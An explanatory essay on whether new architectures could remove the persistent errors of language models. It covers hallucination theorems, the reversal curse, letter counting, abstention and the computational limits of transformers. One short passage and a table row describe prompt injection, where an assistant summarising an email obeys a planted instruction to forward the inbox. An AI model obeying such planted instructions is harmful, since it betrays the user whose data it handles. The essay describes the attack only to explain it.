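# Whether a new architecture could remove the persistent errors of language models, and how to forecast it

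## What counts as a change of architecture, and which errors are in question

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and then writes by predicting repeatedly. Most such models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The models have improved quickly since then, but they still make some kinds of mistakes, such as stating invented facts with confidence and losing their place in long calculations. Researchers disagree about whether a different architecture would end such mistakes, partly because they disagree about what causes them.

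For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked several chatbots in May 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

The usual explanation for this error, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives for the similar case of counting the r's in "strawberry", is that models do not receive text letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and DEEPSEEK reaches the network as D, EEP, SEE and K. On this explanation, the fix is to change how text enters the network, which would be a change of architecture. But the error can also be fixed without a new architecture. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its working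 before it answers, receives tokens too, but it counts letters reliably by spelling the word out and going through it letter by letter. A programmer could also leave both models unchanged and use a few lines of Python to count the letters.

### Five things that people call "the model"

The word "model" covers at least five things, and an error can come from any of them. The architecture is the fixed pattern of computation, including how tokens exchange information and what the network retains. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the probability the network assigns to the correct next token. The training data is the text the network learns from. The inference procedure is how the finished network produces an answer, including how much working it writes first. The scaffold is the set of search tools, code interpreters, memory files and checkers that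 developers attach to the network.

A model's name is a poor guide to which of the five has changed. Raschka points out in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the Code World Model of September 2025, despite its name, is an ordinary transformer whose developers added records of running programs to its training data. He also lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single entry among the standard transformers, so the difference in their letter counting has to come from training and from the written working.

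Existing taxonomies of failure don't always separate errors due to architecture from those due to the training objective or data, and a forecast about new architectures depends on that distinction. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), for example, sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise inside the model, at the prompt, or in the surrounding software. This is useful to an engineer because it separates software failures from the rest, but it groups architecture, objective and data together.

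### The transformer and its rivals

A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a signal that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the original transformer for translation, using stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017).

Each layer begins with attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

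Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing by √d stops the scores of long vectors from growing so large that training stalls. In a model that writes left to right, a mask also sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on what comes after it.

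A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative numbers to zero (in the original version) and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the process again.

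Attention connects any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are. It computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Most rival designs began as attempts to avoid this growth in computation, not to remove errors.

A recurrent model reads tokens in order and uses each one to update a state of fixed size. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the text, but it cannot recover information that the state has dropped. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) explains that in Mamba, a well-known modern example, the incoming token determines how the state changes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a formal duality between attention and state-space models, the class that includes Mamba, so the two approaches are less distinct than they appear.

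Hybrid architectures combine full attention layers with recurrent ones. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear place one full attention layer after every three recurrent layers. According to Raschka, they keep some full attention because recurrent layers compress the past into a fixed-size state and so lose some ability to use the whole context.

A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills in many positions at once over several passes. LLaDA, one of the better-known examples, mainly changes the objective and the inference procedure. It uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 with the mask on later tokens removed. The architecture of a diffusion model can therefore be close to a standard one, even though diffusion looks like the most radical of the rivals and *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, gives it a category of its own.

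Looped models apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can compute for longer before answering. Looping can be combined with other changes, as in *LT2* (2026), which presents looped transformers that use linear, sparse or hybrid attention. The related Tiny Recursive Model has only two layers and 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It does well on Sudoku and maze puzzles but does not handle text.

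Byte-level models drop the tokenizer and process the raw bytes of the text. This gives them direct access to spelling, but it makes sequences much longer and increases the computation required.

Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, differs most from current language models. Its network learns to predict an abstract representation of a missing or future part of the input, instead of the words or pixels.

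### Seven kinds of error

Defining a kind of error requires a test that other people can repeat, not just a screenshot of one silly answer. Seven kinds of error come up often enough to be worth forecasting.

The best-known persistent error is hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute hallucination to training that fits the network to text full of facts with no pattern to learn, and to benchmarks that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Their argument does not depend on a particular architecture, although they acknowledge that an architecture can add errors of its own.

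A second kind of error is the failure to recall a fact in the reverse direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In a more controlled test, they trained GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name. Its accuracy was 96.7% when tested in that order and 0.1% in the reverse order. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the fault lies in what training stores.

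The training objective is the obvious candidate for the cause of the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that learning "A is B" from left to right rewards predicting B from A but doesn't directly reward predicting A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on Gemma 3, a left-to-right transformer with 4 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on reversed facts stayed near zero. When they put a partly masked copy of each sentence before the full one, accuracy rose to 45.0% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words, but it fell back to zero if the mask never covered the item that the test would ask for. The two conditions started from different versions of Gemma, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Architecture may also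 matter, since BERT, an older transformer that reads in both directions, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. Even when the networks succeeded, they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

Changes to the data can also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions and report far better results on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to fix the curse by changing only the training data.

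Spelling and counting errors, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, make a better case for architecture, though a weaker one than people often suppose. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of Ds in a word is the sum of the Ds in its tokens. The vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle learn the count for each token and add them up. Models also miscount the items in a list, but *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that random strings were easier to count, despite having about four times as many tokens per item. In the tests of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen mostly gave the same count, typically 1, whatever the word.

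Models can lose track of a multi-step computation, such as when they multiply long numbers or combine facts that they can recall one by one. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that models go wrong particularly in the middle digits of a product. A popular explanation is that models lose track because they write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000.

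Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Architecture of Errors* that only 5–10% of tokens are real decisions and the rest follow almost automatically. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens can be wrong, each with the same 1% chance of error, the whole answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Their paper is a preprint, mostly by independent researchers, and they concede that long tasks stay hard when the number of decisions grows with the length. Still, their reply shows that the exponential argument depends on assuming that errors are equally likely at every token and independent of each other. Models' ability to write long, coherent answers is evidence against that assumption.

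Models also miss information in long contexts. If a patient's file lists six successive doses of a drug, a model asked for the current dose might return the third. Song and colleagues describe such interference from older entries as much stronger in language models than in people. Some of the research they survey attributes it to attention spreading too thinly over a complex task. A recurrent model could fail for a different reason, because its state might not have retained the right dose.

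Language models normally don't learn lastingly from use, because using a model doesn't change its parameters. A model can accept a user's correction on Monday and repeat the mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday. Developers can store the correction in a memory file, but this doesn't change the parameters either.

Finally, models confuse instructions with data. An assistant asked to summarise an email may follow an instruction inside it, such as one to forward the inbox to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user's request and the email reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and standard attention has no separate channel for instructions.

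The literature does not clearly separate errors caused by architecture from errors caused by training. Song and colleagues class several of these failures as "fundamental", which they define as usually intrinsic to the architecture, but they trace the reversal failure to a one-directional training objective. The causes given below are hypotheses to be tested against the evidence.

| Error class | A repeatable test | Suspected cause (hypothesis) | Where the cause would lie |
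|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed | Facts without a pattern; scoring that rewards guesses | Objective, data |
| Reverse recall | Train on "A is B", ask for A | Training that never predicts A from B | Objective, data; perhaps architecture |
| Spelling and counting | Count letters in random words | Tokens that hide letters; too little practice | Architecture, data, inference |
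| Losing track | Multiply ever longer numbers | Too little computation per token; compounding slips | Architecture, inference |
| Missed information | Ask for the latest of many updates | Diffuse attention, or a state that is too small | Architecture, data |
| No lasting learning | Correct a model, ask again in a new session | Parameters that stay fixed in use | Architecture, objective, scaffold |
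| Instructions and data | Plant a command in a document | One token stream for both | Architecture, data, scaffold |

### Three meanings of "eliminate"

People who ask whether a new architecture will eliminate these errors may want an error rate of zero, a rate too low to matter, or a rate no higher than a careful human's.

Zero errors is the hardest result to promise. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that new kinds of failure can keep appearing in an unbounded domain, so no finite set of fixes covers them all, whereas a narrow job such as reviewing one type of contract may have a short list of recurring faults. A system can also avoid errors by declining most questions. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but few people would find it useful. Anyone who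 claims zero errors therefore has to report the share of questions that the system answers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a future model miscounts the letters in one word out of 10,000, and that a careful person working by eye miscounts one in 1,000. The error remains if the standard is a rate of zero, but not if the standard is the careful person, who makes it ten times as often. Whether the rate is too low to matter depends on the use. Someone checking a crossword will probably never meet the error, while a publisher who runs a million words through the model will print about 100 mistakes. The human standard can also be strict. A careful person asked for a stranger's birthday says that they don't know, so a model that invented a date only one time in a hundred would still do worse.

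No finite test can show that an error's rate is zero. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. A forecast needs a definition of removal that a test can settle, so removal here means that an error's rate falls below a threshold stated in advance.

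### How big a change

Changes of architecture also vary in size. The smallest is a new component in an otherwise familiar network. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) added information about a token's spelling to the vector that represents it. In a model of about 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but accuracy at spelling words backwards stayed at zero.

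A hybrid such as Qwen3-Next is a larger step, since most of its layers no longer use full attention. A purely recurrent model like Mamba replaces attention altogether. LeCun's proposal goes further by changing the objective as well as the architecture, so that the model no longer learns to predict text. Diffusion models are a smaller change than their reputation suggests, because they usually keep attention and still learn to predict text. Looped models mostly reuse familiar layers, and a byte-level model may change little except how it takes in text.

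The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a given error. The spelling component roughly doubled a score but still left almost three in four answers wrong, while R1 counts letters reliably without a new architecture. Size matters more for when a change is adopted. Rabe and colleagues designed their component to work with existing tokenizers and add almost no computation. They admire networks that learn to segment text, which might one day make tokenizers obsolete, but think their complexity makes them riskier to adopt in existing large training runs.

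## Proofs about factual error that hold for any architecture

Several theorems about hallucination apply to any network architecture. If one of them ruled out a low error rate, no new architecture could achieve one. But each theorem depends on assumptions, such as those about how developers train the model, what counts as an error, and whether the model may decline to answer.

### Why writing is harder than checking

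Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to the first stage of training, in which a network learns to imitate a large body of text. This stage produces a base model, which developers turn into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The proof compares writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid ones and errors, a task they call Is-It-Valid. They show that a base model that is bad at sorting must also be bad at writing valid statements.

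The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (the set V) and the others errors (the set E). Half of the test cases in Is-It-Valid come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are random picks from E. A base model gives every statement a probability, so it can serve as a classifier: the statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and as an error if not. The bound is

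err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement written by the model is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test cases that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each erroneous one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between how often they occur in the model's output and how often they occur in its training text.

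The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must write those errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the training text, then about a tenth of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold, give or take δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both valid and below the threshold, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the errors from the two cases gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test cases.

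For example, a question about a person's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier misjudges 10% of cases and δ is 0.02, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 0.18. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the ratio of valid to wrong answers becomes 2/364 and the minimum falls to about 0.17.

A large δ would weaken the bound, but the first stage of training tends to make δ small. That stage penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. If the model puts too much or too little of its total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up reduces the penalty, so training tends to reduce δ. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training and matched it less closely afterwards.

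The proof holds for any architecture because it doesn't depend on how the network computes its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues add that it doesn't rely on next-word prediction either. Any probability distribution over documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, so the bound still applies if a model produces the words in a different order. For example, it applies to a diffusion language model that fits the same text and is just as well calibrated.

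Architecture can still matter because it can affect err_iiv. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and it errs at least half the time. A network that can use the first word of the sentence can avoid this error. The theorem therefore leaves room for a better architecture to help where the data contain a pattern that the present one can't represent, but not where there is no pattern to learn.

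### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already estimated how often a base model must get facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, wrong. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next sighting is of a species not yet in the notebook is then about 20%.

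The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthday facts in new text will be absent from the training text. A calibrated base model assigns about that much probability to such unseen birthdays. The model has no information about which of these are true, and the false ones outnumber the true ones by 364 to 1, so nearly all of that probability falls on false birthdays. The expected error rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%.

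The later version of the theorem, by Kalai and colleagues, covers models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know". The 20% is only approximate, because the guaranteed minimum error rate is the share of facts seen once, minus δ, minus 2/364 in the case of birthdays, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Even with δ at zero, the minimum is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the guaranteed minimum can't be much higher than that share.

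The theorem covers fewer errors than its title might suggest. Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of what a base model writes about lunches should be false. But Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for the first stage of training to cause errors about published articles, which usually appear in several places, such as the author's CV and various indexes, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. They suggest that different architectures or learning algorithms may reduce these errors, which include invented references, among the most notorious hallucinations. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited invented cases.

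### Models that can say "I don't know"

Both bounds apply to base models. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable only for base models. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess can avoid errors altogether. It no longer imitates its training text, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate.

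Post-training could teach a model to do this, but most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten popular ones, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose a new scoring rule, which requires no change to the network. Each question would state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

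A better scoring rule helps only if models can learn to follow it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried two ways of teaching this to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training favours those that score well. Correct answers earned points, wrong answers lost points and abstentions scored zero. Twelve training runs brought no consistent improvement, but each used only 504 questions.

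In the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. The selector was the same model with a small set of extra parameters. The system showed an answer only if the predicted probability was above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

The selector worked better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 20.2% of questions with the filter, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Per thousand questions, both methods gave about 45 wrong answers, but the selector gave 264 correct answers and the filter gave 156. Even with the selector, the system declined more than two-thirds of the questions. On NQ-Open, a question set the selector had not been trained on, it beat the filter but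 scored worse than a system that always abstains. Learned abstention helps to some extent, but it has not yet transferred reliably to new kinds of question.

Part of the difficulty is that models don't make full use of the information they have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its score for the best token that would begin an answer with its score for the best token that would begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model, but it still favoured answering in an average of 27% of the unanswerable cases, ranging from 11% for one version of Qwen to 41% for one version of Gemma.

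Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the network's feed-forward layers and attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer). Components in earlier layers push the model towards answering, and those in later layers push it back towards abstaining, but often too weakly. Strengthening the later components, even by a factor of 1,000, made little difference. A small classifier that read the activity of the whole group made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The order of the layers may contribute to the problem, so a new architecture might help, but much of the improvement was available without one.

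### The price of never being wrong

A model that abstains too often is useless, so it matters how much a model can say without ever being wrong. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this question in 2024 using a game between an algorithm and an opponent. The opponent chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a valid string that it has not yet seen.

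*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) explains that Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes, whatever the opponent chooses, provided that the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result was surprising because earlier work had shown that for most lists no algorithm can work out which language the opponent chose. The algorithm stays valid by restricting itself to smaller and smaller sets of strings, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that this may leave it producing only a narrow part of the language.

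Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists, an algorithm can't avoid mistakes and still be able to produce every valid string. Their result covers a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. To see the difficulty, suppose that the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all but one. If 1,000 has not appeared yet, it may be the missing number, or it may turn up later. The algorithm risks a mistake if it includes 1,000, and risks omitting a valid string if it doesn't. However many numbers the opponent reveals, others remain in the same position.

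Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can achieve both goals, for any list of candidates that can be numbered, if it is given examples of invalid strings. In the example above, being told that 1,000 is invalid resolves the ambiguity. They suggest that feedback in post-training, where a model learns which of its answers are bad, could serve the same purpose.

Another option is to accept a few gaps. An algorithm could avoid every unseen number below the largest one seen so far. It would eventually stop making mistakes, and at any moment it would be avoiding only finitely many valid numbers. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports more generally that an algorithm can be valid and cover almost everything, if coverage means the share of strings reached as one counts along a fixed list. Under a stricter measure that accounts for gaps anywhere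 in the list, there are sets of candidates for which every algorithm that stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large stretches thinly covered. According to *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025), many other natural definitions of breadth make the task almost as hard as identifying the language.

These results describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, so they don't give an error rate for any real model. They also assume a stricter standard than most users need. A model that declines to give a stranger's birthday loses some breadth but can still be useful.

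### Questions designed to defeat every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model that runs on a computer can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture. Their proof uses a diagonal argument. They list all the models in some set and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, to the second question as anything other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a variation, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

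The argument applies to every computer program that answers questions, so it gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another. The proof defines its correct answers only to contradict the models' answers, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about ordinary facts, such as the capital of France.

The proof also allows only one correct answer to each question, so "I don't know" would normally count as a mistake. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. One of its examples is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model can't generate. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) holds instead that a model can avoid hallucinating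 by replying that it can't do what the user asks. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood presented as fact, this view is right, because an honest refusal isn't false.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object on different grounds. They accept that every model may fail on infinitely many questions, but point out that those questions may come up so rarely that the error rate is too low to matter. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards has infinitely many failures, but only about one user in a million will encounter one.

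Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough error-free training data, some training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. The method in their proof is a program that memorises the answers in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. It needs a vast amount of data, because even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10²⁸ questions of 20 characters. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works. The first result means that an infinite number of failures need not matter in practice, but it doesn't show that a real model can achieve a low error rate.

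### Testing a stronger claim

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these arguments and concludes that hallucination reflects limits that no present architecture, scale or training method can overcome. Its first theorem repeats the diagonal argument. The second states that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof contains a slip. It chooses which model question k should contradict by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The theorem still holds, because Xu and colleagues' construction proves it.

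The third theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the model and the list together would be right in every case, which Turing proved impossible.

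This proof is sound, but it allows only two answers, "stops" and "runs forever". A system could instead run the program for an hour, answer "stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise answer "I can't tell". That system would never be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably regard such a refusal as incomplete, but it is not a hallucination.

A further argument, which is true of any architecture, is that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. The fourth theorem is meant to give the number of examples a model needs to learn such facts. Its formula grows without limit as the permitted error rate approaches zero, which can't be right in the simplest case. If there are 1,000 equally common yes-or-no facts and the examples contain no mistakes, about 11,500 random examples are enough to include every fact at least once, with 99% probability. A model that memorised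 them would then make no errors.

The argument is right that no finite model can correctly answer every possible question from memory, but this limit does not force a model to guess when it lacks the answer.

### Looking up the answer

With search, a model no longer has to produce a fact from memory. If it retrieves a page that gives someone's birthday, it only has to copy the date correctly, and software can check the answer against the page. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, since a filter could remove such errors. They also think a database of facts can help even if developers build it entirely from the training data.

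Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples. Adding a tool isn't enough by itself, because a model with a calculator is still a computer program, and the diagonal argument could be applied to the two together. The argument fails only if the outside source can supply the correct answers constructed in the proof.

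However, search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess. Search may also not help with errors such as miscounting letters, where the model has to work out the answer.

### What would escape each proof

Many proposed architectures replace attention with another token mixer, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens. This could remove errors caused by patterns the old network couldn't represent, but it would not avoid limits that apply to every architecture.

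| Result | Would a new token mixer escape it? | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Is-It-Valid bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Only where the old network could not represent a pattern | Abstention, or an objective that does not keep the model calibrated to its training text |
| Facts seen once (Kalai and Vempala) | No | Abstention, search, or data that repeat each fact |
| Breadth and validity (Kalavasis and colleagues) | No | Examples of invalid statements, or accepting gaps |
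| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | No | Honest refusal, if it doesn't count as an error |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | No | Permission to answer "I can't tell" |

Hybrid, looped and byte-level models usually still learn to fit a distribution of text, so the first two bounds apply to them as base models. LeCun's proposal doesn't learn to predict text, so the Is-It-Valid bound doesn't apply to it directly. But changing the objective would not supply a birthday that is missing from the training data. To avoid making one up, the network would still have to look the date up or decline to answer, and developers can also train an ordinary transformer to do either.

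## Proofs about what particular architectures can compute and remember

Architecture is more likely to explain why a model loses track of a computation or misses information in a long text than why it invents someone's birthday. Theorems about the first two errors show that architectures differ in how many steps a network can take before it produces a token, and in how much of the text it can still use by then.

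### Following the ball

A fairground game illustrates most of these theorems. A ball sits under one of five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time, and after n swaps the player has to find the ball. A language model receives the swaps as text ("swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5"), and we assume for now that it must answer without writing anything first. The order of the swaps matters, because if the ball starts in position 1, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3, but reversing the order takes it to position 2.

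A person follows the swaps one by one, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A transformer can't do this while producing a single token, because each layer processes all the tokens at once and results pass only from one layer to the next. A model with 40 layers therefore does 40 rounds of parallel work, however many swaps there are.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, meaning that the longest path from input to answer stays the same length as inputs grow. For an input of length n, the number of gates may grow up to some fixed power of n, such as n³, and a gate may check whether at least k of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer with a fixed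 number of layers computes for one token. If a problem lies outside TC⁰, every such transformer must therefore fail on some sufficiently long inputs.

The game with five cups probably lies outside TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a larger class whose circuits are allowed to get slowly deeper as the input grows. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that tracking rearrangements becomes this hard at five objects. With three or four, a fixed-depth circuit can use shortcuts. The same problem can arise when a program swaps the values of its variables, when characters in a story trade coins, or when a chess record gives only the starting and ending squares of each move.

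"Probably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, although most complexity theorists believe it is. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The theorem also assumes that the bits available for each number in the network grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is about enough to number the tokens (10 bits for 1,000 tokens, 20 for a million). Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), the TC⁰ limit holds even at precisions far beyond what is practical. If the number of bits is fixed, as in real hardware, the limit is tighter, and in theory the network can't even take a majority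 vote over a long enough input.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers. In its version of the game, each move rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways, and the model must name the overall rearrangement, so a guess is right one time in 60. Without writing out intermediate steps, a two-layer model could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Training gave the models the correct result after every move, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

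### Writing the steps down

A model that is allowed to write a chain of thought can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each new note requires only the previous note and the next swap. Writing n notes gives the model n sequential passes through the network.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little to what a transformer can compute, so about 10 notes for 1,000 swaps would not be enough in general. A chain proportional to the input length is enough for the cups and for any other task that requires tracking a finite number of states. If the chain can be as long as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*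 (2024) shows that T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit of T gates.

Experiments by He and colleagues on small transformers support this. When the models wrote down every intermediate result, they answered correctly at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing would give. Filler tokens allow more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. Models that wrote down only every k-th result also did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't imply this last failure, because a four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass. The models probably just didn't learn to do this in training.

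Chain of thought can make a task solvable in theory, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will solve it. He and colleagues also gave the game to Qwen3-32B, an open model that is far from today's best, as a description of an object turning through a series of rotations. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight.

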